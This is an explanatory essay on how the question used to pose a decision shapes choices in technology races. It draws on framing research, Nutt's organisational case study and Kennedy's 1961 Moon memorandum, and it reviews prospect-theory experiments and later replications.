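# How the Framing of Questions Shapes Decisions Under Threat in Technology Races

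## What is a question frame, and how can it steer a decision?

A question frame is the question someone uses to pose a decision, together with what it assumes and what would count as an answer. A cabinet that asks "How do we get the weapon first?" assumes that somebody will get it and that being first matters. A date and a budget would count as an answer, but a treaty would not. Political scientists, psychologists, economists and philosophers have all studied how far such assumptions shape people's choices, though usually under other names.

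The framing of questions is especially relevant to technology races, in which each side speeds up a technology because it believes another may get it first. People in a race often decide under perceived threat, the belief that they may lose something vital, whether or not the danger is real. Their decisions can lead to escalation, a step that raises the scale, speed or danger of a competition or conflict. A frame may help cause such a step, or it may only reflect a danger that would have led to the same step anyway. The main difficulty in studying framing is telling these two cases apart.

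### Where the options come from

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy's advisers weighed a blockade, an air strike and an invasion. Graham Allison's classic 1971 study offered several ways of understanding how they chose among these options. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book he first published with the psychologist James Voss in 1998, the political scientist Donald Sylvan (2018) asked why those options came up in the first place. He argued that research on foreign policy, whether it used game theory or more traditional methods, mostly explained the choice between options and neglected where the options came from.

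Sylvan and Voss called the neglected part problem representation. It is the picture of a situation (what is wrong, who is responsible, what the goal is) from which people generate options. The option set consists of the courses of action they then consider, as opposed to all those available. According to Voss (2018), in *On the Representation of Problems*, decision-makers arrive at a state's interests, which are not simply given, by building a model of the situation from their own knowledge and beliefs and then acting on it. They have little way to check the model except to see whether it works.

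The American intervention in Somalia in the early 1990s shows how a change in the representation of a problem can change the options considered. The intervention began as an operation to distribute humanitarian aid. In a 2001 review of the book for REEI, a Spanish journal of international studies, Florentino Rodao recounts that two of its contributors traced the later failure to an oversimplified picture of the country. Washington came to blame Somalia's troubles on Mohammed Farah Aidid, who led one of several rival factions. The hunt for Aidid became the task, and the natural options were then ways of catching him.

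The gap that Sylvan and Voss identified remained long afterwards, and *Problem Representation, Option Generation, and Poliheuristic Theory* (2016) reports an experiment that starts from it. Poliheuristic theory is a well-supported account of how leaders weigh and choose among policy options, but it does not explain how the initial set of options arises.

### Rewording the options, or asking something else

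In psychology, framing usually means describing the same options in different words, which is called equivalence framing. *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (Druckman, 2001) gives the example of an economic programme that will result in 95 per cent employment, or in 5 per cent unemployment. The two descriptions are logically the same, but people may rate the programme higher when they read the employment figure.

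Rewording often works by moving the reference point, the state against which a person judges an outcome as a gain or a loss. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, describe a gambler who has lost $140 at the races and is considering a $10 bet on a long shot in the last race. If the gambler measures from the money now in hand, the bet offers a gain of $140 or a loss of $10. If the gambler measures from the start of the day, it offers a chance to break even, at the risk of being down $150 instead of $140. Their theory predicts that gamblers who measure from the start of the day will take more risks, and bets on long shots are in fact most popular in the last race. A government that believes it has already fallen behind a rival may be in a similar position.

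A question can also steer a decision by changing which considerations people have in mind. People's opinions about a Ku Klux Klan rally can depend on whether they see it as an issue of free speech or of public safety. These are different considerations rather than two descriptions of one fact, and Druckman calls their influence an emphasis framing effect. An older survey found a similar effect. Only 36 per cent of Americans said that the United States should let in reporters from Communist newspapers, but 73 per cent said so if they had first answered whether a Communist country should let in American reporters. The earlier question had brought a norm of even-handedness to mind.

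The boundary is not always clear, because logically equivalent wordings can still carry different information. Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, notes that a politician who says two-thirds of voters support a policy, rather than the equally true "one-third oppose it", also hints at their own view.

A question frame can add new options to a decision as well as shift emphasis among existing ones. In *Framing*, Grüne-Yanoff (2016) distinguishes a narrow sense of framing from a wide one. The narrow sense covers how the description and structuring of a particular decision problem affect the choice. The wide sense starts from the fact that someone has to define the problem before anyone can analyse it. Experimenters have mostly studied redescription, partly because it is easy to manipulate in a laboratory. There is therefore plenty of evidence on wording, but it bears only indirectly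 on what happens when a government asks the wrong question.

### A simple model

The economists Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, write a decision as a pair, where A is the set of alternatives and f is a frame, such as the order of the names on a ballot. The frame can vary while the alternatives stay the same, and it affects people's choices even though it should make no difference to a rational chooser.

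For a question frame that restriction has to go. Let q be the question that someone has asked, and A(q) the option set that it brings into view. The decision-maker picks the option *a* from A(q) for which this sum is highest:

Σₛ p(s|q) × u(a, s|q)

Here *s* is a possible state of the world, p(s|q) is the probability the decision-maker assigns to it, and u(a, s|q) is how good the result of option *a* would be in that state. For each option on the list, the decision-maker multiplies how good each result would be by how likely it is, adds up the products, and then chooses the option with the largest total.

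In this model, the question can change which options are on the list (A), what the decision-maker believes (p), and what counts as success (u). These match the parts of Tversky and Kahneman's definition of a decision frame, the decision-maker's "conception of the acts, outcomes, and contingencies" that go with a choice. A minister can calculate perfectly over A(q) and still miss the best course available if the question leaves it off the list.

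In a similar example from Salant and Rubinstein, a chooser with limited attention notices x first, then y, then z, but would like z best and x least. If there is time to consider only two alternatives, the chooser takes y and never considers z. A question frame can set the order in which the chooser notices the alternatives.

### Three questions about one device

Suppose two rival states, North and South, could each build a device that blinds the other's satellites. North has to decide what to do without knowing whether South will build the device regardless or only if North does. It gives each possibility a probability of one half. The scores below run from 0, where North loses the use of its satellites, to 100, where they are safe and North has given up nothing. All the numbers are invented.

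| North's option | South builds regardless | South builds only if North does | Expected value | Questions that bring it into view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait and watch | 10 | 70 | 40 | All of them |
| Build the device | 45 | 45 | 45 | "Can they build it?" and "What would keep our satellites safe?" |
| Harden the satellites | 50 | 60 | 55 | "What would keep our satellites safe?" |
| Offer a mutual halt with inspections | 30 | 90 | 60 | "What would make both of us stop?" |

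Building scores the same in both columns because, once North builds, South ends up with a device either way.

If North's leaders ask "Can they build it?", their experts study South's laboratories and report that it can. The leaders then choose between building, worth 45, and waiting, worth 40, so they build. If they ask "What would keep our satellites safe?", they consult engineers who know about shielding, and they choose hardening, worth 55. They consider the best option, a halt worth 60, only when somebody asks "What would make both of us stop?" Grüne-Yanoff describes a similar contrast in game theory between players who ask "What should I do?" and players who ask "What should we do?" In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, those who ask about "we" cooperate. North's halt is a "we" option and has the usual risk, since North gets only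 30 if South means to build regardless.

So far the question has changed only the list, but it can also change beliefs. Standard economic models explain choices by people's goals and information and have no separate place for questions, according to a profile of the philosopher Daniel Hoek in the Kellogg Center's *PPE Research Fellow Focus*. But *Questions in Action* (Hoek, 2022) identifies the column headings of a payoff table as a question. In North's table that question is "Will South build regardless?" Officials who ask "Can they build it?" instead divide the possibilities by whether South is able to build it. In both columns of the table, South is able to build it, so North could learn a great deal about South's laboratories and still have no idea which column it was in.

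Hoek also argues that a belief guides action only when a person faces the question that the belief answers. In one of his stories, a sphinx offers to make a traveller rich for naming an English word that ends in "-mt". The traveller gives up, but that night writes "dreamt" in a letter home. A foreign ministry could be in the same position. Its files might contain a diplomat's report that South would rather not build, but the report would go unused because nobody asked what South wanted.

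Suppose North's officials slide from "they can" to "they will" and raise the probability that South builds regardless from 0.5 to 0.8. The halt drops to 42 and building stays at 45, so if an adviser now proposes the halt, it loses even to building. The adviser has added the missing option, but the earlier question has already changed the officials' estimate of what South will do.

A question frame can also change what counts as success. "How do we get it first?" is a race frame, a question frame that takes the race as given and considers only how to win it. Under this frame, North succeeds if its device is ready a year before South's, even though each state can blind the other once both devices are ready. A halt counts as failure whatever South does.

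### Did the frame matter?

A rival explanation is that North's leaders may have already decided to build, and asked "Can they build it?" because they wanted to hear a yes. The political scientist Stephen Krasner held a general version of this view, that ideas legitimated existing practices and did not open up new alternatives. Jacobsen (1995) quotes Krasner in *Much Ado About Ideas*, a review of research on economic policy. Jacobsen allowed ideas a larger part in how interests form, but judged the claim that they have a force independent of all interests to be "misconceived and unproved". Jacobsen also quotes E. E. Schattschneider, who held that whoever defines the alternatives has power. If Schattschneider was right, a frame can have real effects and still serve the interests of the people who chose the question.

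Leaders' public statements are not enough to show how they understood a decision. Druckman distinguishes frames in communication, the words a speaker uses, from frames in thought, the way a person understands a situation, and the two can differ. Scholars of historical analogies have debated whether leaders reason with analogies or only use them to justify their choices. Khong (1992), in *Analogies at War*, a study of the American decisions on Vietnam in 1965, argues that leaders do both. *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action* reports experiments in which analogies raised the American public's confidence in its leaders' foreign policy decisions. A president who decided for other reasons would therefore have good reason to cite an analogy afterwards, so documents written before a decision are better evidence of a leader's thinking than speeches given after it.

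Anyone who says that a frame mattered, whether for the hydrogen bomb or for AI, therefore has to show that another question was available at the time and that asking it would have changed the outcome. Both are claims about what did not happen, and Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, sets out rules for making such claims responsibly. The most important here is the minimal-rewrite rule, under which a counterfactual should change as little of the real past as possible. Supposing that one hesitating president had answered differently is a small change, but supposing that the Soviet Union had been democratic in 1945 is a large one, because whatever made it democratic would have altered too much else.

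Historians disagree about how to decide which alternatives were available. Levy quotes Niall Ferguson, who would count only those that evidence from the time shows contemporaries considered. This rule sensibly guards against wishful thinking, but it would exclude the strongest effect a question frame could have, which is to keep an option from being considered at all. Paul Schroeder would also include possibilities that contemporaries failed to see. A workable middle course is to require that someone in a position to be heard asked the other question, even if the leaders ignored it. In North's case, one unanswered memo to the minister about what would make both sides stop would be enough.

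Showing that the outcome would have changed is usually harder. Levy cites Frank Harvey's argument that Al Gore, as president, would probably have gone to war in Iraq just as George W. Bush did. Rivals' responses to what a state does can also lead back to the original outcome. Hindsight adds to the difficulty, since people who know how a story ended tend to think that ending was always likely.

For North, the halt scores higher than hardening only if the probability that South builds regardless is below 0.6. Above that, a well-informed North could have asked "What would make both of us stop?" and would still have rejected the halt. Asking "What would keep our satellites safe?" would have changed North's decision at any probability above 0.2, because hardening then scores higher than both building and waiting. Below 0.2, North would have waited whether it asked that question or "Can they build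 it?" But if South was set on building, a better question in North would have changed only North's decision and would not have affected South's device.

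## How does a question decide which options are looked for?

North's options were already listed in a table, but in a real organisation people have to search for options, and the question determines where they look. The process usually starts with a signal, such as a rival's launch or a growing number of complaints. Someone then states what is wrong and what needs doing about it. That statement gives everyone a goal, and staff can tell from it which answers would be welcome and which would seem irrelevant. They search within those limits, and the leader chooses from what they find.

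*Surprising but true* (Nutt, 1999) describes an Ohio agency that went through all these steps and missed the answer. Its director saw a growing backlog of appeals over social security benefits and called for a change in how the office handled them. The staff analysed the backlog and proposed grouping similar claims and processing them together. The backlog kept growing until a claim took a year. Then the director found the cause by chance, a loophole in the law that had accidentally relaxed the eligibility rules, and told the legislature, which closed it. The staff had been looking for faster ways to handle claims. If the director had asked why so many more people were claiming, someone would have had a reason to read the law.

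A leader can reject the whole list and ask for another. But every option on it fits the question, so the leader can't tell from the list that a better option is missing.

### What became of 356 decisions

Nutt, a management scientist at Ohio State University, spent two decades studying how organisational decisions turn out. His 356 cases came from medium to large organisations in the United States and Canada and mostly concerned everyday matters such as new products, equipment, pricing and staffing. In each organisation, a senior executive suggested a current decision and supplied documents about it. Nutt separately asked the decision-maker and one other participant what steps they had taken, then revised his written summary until both accepted it. He left out cases in which they could not agree. Two of the decision-maker's colleagues reported whether the organisation had put the decision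 to use, and Nutt checked again two years after its first use.

Nutt then sorted the cases by how the manager had set the direction of the search. Some managers began with a ready-made idea, some analysed a problem, and some named a result they wanted. A small group showed their colleagues that comparable organisations were achieving more, a tactic he calls intervention.

| How the manager set the direction | The question this amounts to | Decisions | Still in use after two years | In full use after two years |
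|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made idea | "How do we make this work?" | 131 | 56% | 42% |
| Problem | "What is wrong, and how do we fix it?" | 92 | 55% | 44% |
| Objective | "What would get us this result?" | 107 | 70% | 58% |
| Intervention | "Others do better, so what would close the gap?" | 26 | 96% | 92% |

One of the ready-made ideas was a solar heat pump. During an energy crisis, another firm offered an air-conditioning manufacturer a licence to sell the pump if the manufacturer would develop a key part, the heat wheel. The manufacturer's engineers spent eight years looking for a durable material that retained moisture, and never found one. The chief executive gave up only when energy became cheaper. In all that time, according to Nutt, nobody asked "How do we increase sales?" or looked for another product that would go well with air conditioners.

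Nutt argues that starting from an objective works better because people who know what result is wanted can look anywhere for ways to achieve it. People who start from a problem tend to look only within it, so a company worried about its advertising considers only advertising. They also become defensive, since somebody may be blamed. Managers developed more than one option in fewer than a fifth of the decisions, and success rates rose from 56 to 70 per cent when they did.

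With more than a hundred cases in each group, chance alone would seldom produce the 16-percentage-point gap between objectives and ready-made ideas. A bigger worry is that Nutt did not assign managers to tactics at random. Managers with more time and easier decisions may have set objectives, while those making hard decisions in a hurry may have taken the first idea. Nutt also learned about the tactics from interviews, and people make their decisions sound more orderly than they were.

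The most striking figure, 92 per cent, is probably also the least informative. It rests on only 26 decisions, and the managers involved also spent a lot of time talking to key people and explaining why a change was needed. Nutt reports intervention again as a way of putting decisions into practice, with the same number of cases and the same success rates. So we cannot tell from this figure how much of the success came from stating the need well and how much from winning people over.

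Another limitation is that Nutt counted a decision as a success if the organisation put it into use. By that standard, a missile programme succeeds once the missiles are in service, even if the rival then builds more. Nutt found that the decisions organisations used tended to get higher ratings for value, but the ratings came from people inside the organisation. Few of the decisions concerned security, though some cases came from the Navy and the Air Force. Others, such as a hospital's choice of billing system, involved no armed rival who would respond.

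An objective also narrows the search. In one of Nutt's successful cases, an insurer told a hospital that it was overstaffed and threatened to pay it less. The chief executive set a savings target and let the departments decide how to meet it, but the target gave nobody a reason to ask whether the insurer was right.

### Options that never come to mind

Nutt's managers mostly had other people search for them, but something similar can happen inside one person's head. According to poliheuristic theory, leaders first reject any option that fails on some essential point, whatever its other merits, and then weigh the remaining options more carefully. In a conference paper, *Integrating Problem Representation, Image Theory, and the Poliheuristic Theory of Decision Making*, Keller and Yang (2011) proposed that a leader's picture of the problem affects the decision before either step begins.

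The 2016 version of *Problem Representation, Option Generation, and Poliheuristic Theory* treats this as unconscious screening. In a simulated foreign policy crisis, the way participants represented the problem affected which options occurred to them. The most notable element of that representation was perceived threat, which helped determine which options participants thought of at all.

The result affects how the records of a real decision should be read. If a leader considers an option and rejects it, a memo or minute may give the reasons. An option that nobody thought of leaves no such record, so a reader can't tell from the file whether it was overlooked or not worth considering. Like other simulations, the experiment is limited because nobody in it risks a war. It also concerns what occurs to individuals, while in a government another official may well think of the missing option. Whether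 that official's paper reaches the decision-makers depends partly on the question they are answering.

### Kennedy's memorandum of 20 April 1961

On 12 April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit the Earth. President Kennedy first responded by looking for a contest somewhere else. In *Planning for a Lunar Journey*, the political scientist John Logsdon quotes him telling reporters that afternoon that catching up in space would take time, and that he hoped the United States would "go in other areas where we can be first", with more lasting benefits to mankind. One such area was extracting fresh water cheaply from the sea, which Kennedy said would dwarf any other scientific accomplishment. Time's *Saline Solution?* called the idea "an old scientific daydream". James Webb, the head of NASA, said on the day of Gagarin's flight that he was more interested in steady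 progress than in being first.

Two days after the flight, Representative King told a House committee that the three great prizes in the space race were the first satellite, the first man in space, and the first man to go to the Moon and back. The Soviets led two to nothing. That evening Kennedy asked his advisers whether the United States could catch up anywhere, and whether it could go round the Moon or land on it first. On 19 April, as the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba was collapsing, he asked Vice President Lyndon Johnson what he would recommend in space. Johnson suggested holding hearings and asked for a memorandum to serve as their charter.

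Kennedy (1961), in *Memorandum for Vice President*, put five questions:

1. Could the United States beat the Soviets with a laboratory in space, a trip around the Moon, a rocket landing on the Moon, or a rocket that took a man there and back? Was there any other space programme that "promises dramatic results in which we could win"?
2. How much more would it cost?
3. Were people working 24 hours a day on existing programmes, and if not, why not?
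4. Should large rockets use nuclear, chemical or liquid fuel, or some combination?
5. Was the country making its maximum effort and achieving the necessary results?

The first question ruled out any programme that was not dramatic or in which the United States could not win, however useful it was. Poliheuristic theory describes a similar first stage. The rest of the memorandum is mainly about money, working hours and engines, which are things to settle once the goal is clear.

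By Nutt's classification, this was a fairly good way to start. Kennedy named a result, listed some candidates and invited others, without imposing a solution. Two days later NASA's deputy administrator, Hugh Dryden, went through the candidates with Johnson. The table below applies the two filters to Dryden's answers in *Discussion Notes by the Deputy Administrator*. He commented on drama only for the lunar sample and the communications satellites, so the other entries in the drama column are inferences.

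| Programme | Could the United States win? | Was it dramatic? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory for several people | No chance, since the Soviets already had the capability | Yes | Fails on winning |
| Crewed trip around the Moon | A chance, perhaps by 1966 | Yes | Passes |
| Instruments landed on the Moon | Doubtful, since the Soviets could do it at once if they chose | Somewhat | Fails on winning |
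| Crewed landing and return | A chance, perhaps in 1967 | Yes | Passes |
| Sample brought back from the Moon | Doubtful, since the Soviets could do it as soon or sooner | Yes | Fails on winning |
| Communications satellites | Already ahead | Less than crewed flight | Fails on drama |
| Weather satellites | Already ahead | Little | Fails on drama |

If Kennedy had kept to his question of 12 April, about where America could be first and do lasting good, communications and weather satellites would have been near the top of the list. The United States was ahead in both fields. Dryden thought that communications satellites would directly benefit people throughout the world, and that better forecasts might prevent disasters from typhoons and hurricanes.

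Dryden's figures also show the cost of insisting on winning. Under the plans NASA had inherited from the Eisenhower administration, a crewed landing would have come after 1970 but before 1975. NASA had recently estimated the cost of that programme at $22.3 billion over the ten years to 1970. An accelerated programme aimed at a landing in 1967 would cost $33.7 billion over the same period, about half as much again. Dryden explained that the $11.4 billion increase came largely from paying for the programme in a shorter time.

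NASA's planners had chosen a crewed Moon landing as the next goal in mid-1959, before Kennedy asked his question. They chose it on technical grounds, with no instruction to beat anyone. Kennedy's question made this distant goal urgent and brought the target date forward by at least three years.

### Different answers to the same question

Johnson also sent the memorandum to Wernher von Braun, who had led the development of Germany's V-2 rocket and now ran NASA's rocket centre in Alabama. His reply, *Wernher von Braun to the Vice President of the United States* (1961), explains why the hardest candidate was also the most promising. He thought the United States had no good chance of being first with a laboratory in space, but a "sporting chance" of being first to send a crew around the Moon. The Soviets could make that trip in 1962 or 1963 if they sent only one man and accepted more danger.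 But a Moon landing needed a rocket about ten times as powerful as any the Soviets had shown, and they probably did not have one. Both countries would have to develop it, so the Soviet lead would matter much less. Von Braun rated the American chance of landing first as "excellent" and gave 1967 or 1968 as the date.

He accepted Kennedy's aim of winning, but not all of his assumptions about how to do it. Working around the clock would not speed up research, he wrote, because tired people make mistakes. A second shift would help, but not a third. His main advice was to choose very few goals, such as a landing, and to put the rest of the space programme on the "back burner".

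Johnson's signed reply to Kennedy, *Evaluation of Space Program* (Johnson, 1961), was broader. It made "leadership" in space the goal, so some of the rejected programmes became options again. Satellites for communications, weather, navigation and mapping could make "useful strides toward world leadership" sooner than a landing could. Johnson thought the country could conceivably be first around the Moon and first to land on it by 1966 or 1967, at an average extra cost of about $1 billion a year. He also called crewed exploration of the Moon essential whether or not the Americans got there first, though Kennedy's question did not require him to say so.

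The replies agreed on the main recommendation, perhaps partly because of who was asked. Von Braun would be building the rocket. Johnson had pressed for a larger space programme ever since the first Soviet satellite in 1957, and he invited three businessmen friends to the discussions. Logsdon recounts that nobody asked the President's Science Advisory Committee, as a body, for its opinion. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, left the committee out because he considered the issue political, and he told Kennedy that it would never accept such spending on scientific grounds. Science experts were a natural choice for advice on what was worth learning in space, but they had less to offer on how to win a contest for prestige.

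According to American Spacecraft's *Reevaluating NASA's Priorities*, Johnson also pressed people who had reservations by asking whether they would rather be a second-rate nation or spend a little money. That question left them only one respectable answer. Webb wanted to wait for a detailed technical study, but on 5 May, with a trip to Asia coming up, Johnson told the agencies to produce joint recommendations by 8 May, several weeks earlier than they had expected.

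Kennedy announced the goal of a Moon landing to Congress on 25 May. Johnson had wanted progress on several fronts, but in practice Kennedy came closer to von Braun's narrower advice. Literary Hub's *The Political Drama That Almost Grounded Project Apollo* reproduces a conversation taped in late 1962, in which Webb resisted calling the landing NASA's top priority and Kennedy insisted that it was. Kennedy said other programmes could slip by six or nine months without strategic harm, but reaching the Moon second would be "like being second any time".

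### What the question left out

A joint mission to the Moon could not answer Kennedy's question, because the United States could not beat the Soviets there by going with them. Yet the idea was in the State Department's *Draft Proposals for US–USSR Space Cooperation*, which an official had circulated on 14 April. A copy went to Dryden that day, eight days before he answered Johnson. The draft suggested that each country might send about three people to the Moon and bring them back as part of a coordinated effort, or that the two might run a single lunar programme. It warned that unchecked competition in such fields might prove "dangerous as well as wasteful".

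Dryden's notes and von Braun's reply do not mention the idea. Johnson ruled it out in passing, writing that the Americans could not expect the Russians to share the benefits of their experience and would have to do these things themselves.

It would have been useful to compare cooperation with NASA's accelerated plan. The drafters put the cost of a lunar programme at very roughly $10 billion to $30 billion, and one advantage they saw in cooperation was that neither side would work under unnecessary time pressure. Time pressure accounted for most of the extra $11.4 billion in NASA's plan. The drafters also acknowledged that one side might withdraw and wreck the whole programme, that Soviet engineers would have to see American rockets up close, and that Congress might not pay.

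This meets the first test for saying that a frame mattered, since people in a position to be heard had asked another question. The second test, whether the outcome would have changed, is harder to meet. The drafters admitted that earlier American attempts to arrange much smaller exchanges had failed almost completely. Kennedy also kept pursuing cooperation. On the day of his speech to Congress he told advisers to offer the Soviets a range of choices for cooperation, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *How the US and the Soviet Union Made Unsuccessful Attempts to Collaborate* (2025), and that June in Vienna he raised a joint lunar flight with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The National Security Archive's *US-Soviet Cooperation in Outer Space, Part 1* (2021) describes his September 1963 speech at the United Nations, in which he proposed a joint expedition to the Moon and asked why the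 two countries should duplicate each other's research, construction and spending. TerraDaily reports that Khrushchev's government turned him down.

An offer made before the Americans announced a race might have gone better, but the record gives little reason to count on it. The memorandum kept the options of winning and cooperating separate. Johnson's review covered the dates and costs of winning, while other officials worked on cooperation. By the time Kennedy proposed cooperation to Khrushchev, he had already committed the country to landing on its own.

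Kennedy had also confined the question to space, but here he seems to have known what he was leaving out. Wiesner recalled long conversations about whether some achievement on Earth, such as desalting the ocean or helping poor countries develop, could serve instead. They concluded that nothing else would do, partly because space had so many military overtones. Wiesner thought another president might have told the country that it would go at its own pace and let the Russians be first.

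### Had Kennedy already chosen the Moon?

One objection is that Kennedy already wanted to go to the Moon and wrote his question to get that answer. Three of the four programmes he named were trips there. David Bell, his budget director, told Logsdon that Kennedy must have been fairly sure of his plans before he sent the memorandum, and that he asked because he was counting on a yes. The journalist Hugh Sidey, who sat in on part of the 14 April meeting, later wrote in Time that he believed Kennedy had made the decision that evening.

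Sidey later added to his story, however. The Space Review points out that the article he wrote just after the meeting described a president agonising over the cost. He first wrote in 1979 that Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's aide, had come out of a private talk with the president and said "We are going to the Moon." Another article in The Space Review argues that the remark would prove little even if Sorensen made it, because Kennedy had given his advisers a question to answer and had not yet told them what to do. In Sidey's early account, Kennedy says he can decide whether the effort is worth it "when we know more".

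Kennedy also took office with no strong desire to go to the Moon. Logsdon writes in GW Magazine that Kennedy knew or cared little about the space programme in January 1961. American Spacecraft's *The Soviet Challenge Renewed* recounts that NASA asked for much more money in March and Kennedy declined to commit himself to a bigger programme. He approved a modest increase for large rockets and expected to decide the future of crewed flight in the autumn.

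The day after sending the memorandum, Kennedy told reporters that if the country could get to the Moon before the Russians, it should. He also said he did not want to spend the money without a careful scientific judgement about whether the country could succeed or would only come second again. At the meeting on 14 April, Dryden had put the cost of a crash programme at perhaps $40 billion and the chance of winning at no better than even. Kennedy therefore had a rough idea of the answer when he wrote the question, but he could not be sure of it. If von Braun had reported that the Soviets were already building the larger rocket, a landing would have failed the test of whether the country could win, as the laboratory did.

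The evidence best fits two decisions made at different times. By 20 April Kennedy had probably decided to answer the Soviets in space with something they could not do first. Gagarin's reception around the world and the anger in Congress pushed him towards that decision, and Wiesner thought the Bay of Pigs put him "in a mood to run harder". The memorandum expressed this decision but did little to cause it. The demand for a visible success would have been the same had the wording been different. But Kennedy had not yet settled on a programme, a date or a budget, and the memorandum's question influenced those choices. It made the satellites in which the United States already led a weaker option, and it gave NASA a reason to propose spending 50% more to reach the Moon in 1967.

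## How much does wording change choices, and does it change those of leaders?

Researchers can't rerun April 1961 with a different memorandum to Vice President Johnson, but they can run experiments that randomly assign people to one wording or another. If the groups are large enough, a big difference in their answers almost certainly comes from the wording.

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Tversky and Kahneman asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine a disease outbreak that would kill 600 Americans if nobody acted, and to choose one of two programmes to fight it. One group read about the programmes in terms of lives saved, and the other in terms of deaths.

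| Wording | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | 200 people are saved: 72% chose this | One chance in three of saving all 600, two in three of saving nobody: 28% |
| Deaths (155 students) | 400 people die: 22% chose this | One chance in three that nobody dies, two in three that all 600 die: 78% |

Both rows describe the same programmes, since saving 200 people out of 600 means 400 die. Yet the share of students choosing the sure option was 50 percentage points lower when they read about deaths. University faculty and physicians showed the same reversal. Either the sure option or the gamble is a reasonable choice, but a consistent person would choose the same one in both rows.

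### Why people gamble to avoid losses

Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory. Barberis (2012), in *Thirty Years of Prospect Theory in Economics*, writes that many researchers consider it the best available description of how people evaluate risk in experiments. According to the theory, the wording of the disease problem sets the reference point. Students who read that 200 people will be saved compare this with 600 deaths and see a gain, while those who read that 400 will die compare it with no deaths and see a loss.

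Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put numbers on this. They had 25 graduate students choose repeatedly between gambles and sure sums of money, and then estimated how much a gain or loss of size x mattered to the typical student:

v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain

v(x) = −2.25 × x^0.88 for a loss

Because the exponent is below 1, each additional dollar or life matters a little less than the one before. The 2.25 means a loss hurts more than twice as much as an equal gain pleases.

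Suppose the students in the disease experiment valued lives in the same way. Saving 600 people is then worth about 2.63 times as much as saving 200, rather than three times as much. A one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth a third of that, or about 88 per cent of the value of saving 200 for certain, so most people take the sure gain.

In the other version, 600 deaths feel about 1.43 times as bad as 400. Two-thirds of 1.43 is 0.95, so the gamble feels about 5 per cent less bad than the sure loss. The factor of 2.25 makes no difference here because it multiplies both options.

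Five per cent seems too little to make 78 per cent of students gamble. Prospect theory has a second part, however, which is that people do not take probabilities at face value. They give small probabilities too much weight and moderate and large ones too little. The 1992 formula for the weight of a probability p is

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

where c is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A one-in-three chance of a gain gets a weight of 0.34, which is almost exactly right. But a two-in-three chance of a loss gets a weight of only 0.56. With that weight, the gamble hurts about 19 per cent less than the sure loss. On these estimates, people gamble with deaths mainly because they underrate a large chance of disaster.

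### When a leader feels behind

The same arithmetic suggests why a leader who feels behind may accept more risk. Suppose North has 40 fewer satellites than South. A crash programme has an even chance of bringing North level, but if it fails, North will be 80 behind. On average, North ends up 40 behind, the same as without the programme.

If North's leaders think they ought to be level with South, doing nothing is a sure loss of 40, while the programme offers an even chance of losing 80 or losing nothing. Being 80 behind feels about 1.84 times as bad as being 40 behind, so an even chance of it feels 0.92 times as bad, or 8 per cent less bad than the sure loss, and they go ahead. If they measure from where they are now, the programme offers an even chance of gaining 40 or losing 40. They turn it down because losses count for more than twice as much as gains of the same size.

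Leaving aside the weighting of probabilities, leaders who judge gains and losses relative to parity would accept the programme with any chance of success above 46 per cent, while those who judge them relative to their present position would want at least 69 per cent.

Real leaders may behave this way. In April 2022, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer suggested that Vladimir Putin might take greater military risks because the invasion of Ukraine had gone worse than he expected, according to Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022). Prospect theory would predict this, but so would simpler explanations. For example, a ruler who expects to lose power after a defeat has good reason to gamble, whatever his reference point.

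### Splitting a decision into parts

The disease problem involves a matter of taste, since neither programme is better than the other. In another of their 1981 experiments, Tversky and Kahneman got people to choose something plainly worse. They asked 150 people to make two choices together:

1. A sure gain of $240, or a 25 per cent chance of gaining $1,000.
2. A sure loss of $750, or a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000.

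Most people, 73 per cent, took the sure gain and gambled on the loss. That pair gives a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. Only 3 per cent did the opposite, gambling on the gain and taking the sure loss. That pair gives a 25 per cent chance of winning $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether the person wins or loses. When another 86 people saw the two pairs already added up, all of them chose the better one. People also made the mistake when they played a similar version for real money.

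Governments are prone to the same mistake if one office decides on a weapon, another decides on a treaty, and nobody considers their combined effect.

People can also go wrong when a question tells them to suppose that something has already happened. In one game, players had a 75 per cent chance of being eliminated in the first round with nothing. Before it began, they had to choose what they would get if they reached the second round, and 74 per cent preferred a sure $30 to an 80 per cent chance of $45. Other people were offered the same odds in a single step, as a 25 per cent chance of $30 or a 20 per cent chance of $45, and only 42 per cent chose the $30. The first group had treated the $30 as certain, though they would probably not reach the second round.

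A question that begins "If South builds the device..." could mislead North's leaders in a similar way. It would also do them more harm, because a mutual halt does best in the case the question leaves out, where South does not build.

### How well the effect has held up

The disease effect is real, but probably smaller than it looked in 1981. In 2014, 36 teams of researchers repeated the experiment. The effect they found was between 53 and 67 per cent of its original size, according to Gaines (2025) in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*.

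Part of the effect comes from a flaw in the original wording, which gave only half of the sure option's result. Students read either that 200 people would be saved or that 400 would die, but never both, while the gamble always included both the good and the bad outcome. People may therefore have been reacting to a cheerful or grim description of the sure option. Earlier studies had suggested that the effect appeared only when the descriptions were mismatched in this way.

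In *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, DeKay and Dou (2024) tested 81 variants of the framing effect on 906 people online and 521 students. Mismatched descriptions explained only part of the effect. People still responded to the wording when every option gave both halves of the result, although only 97 participants had seen such complete descriptions. In *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete*, DeKay (2026) therefore repeated the experiment with 1,697 Americans and found that the effect persisted among the 477 who chose between complete descriptions.

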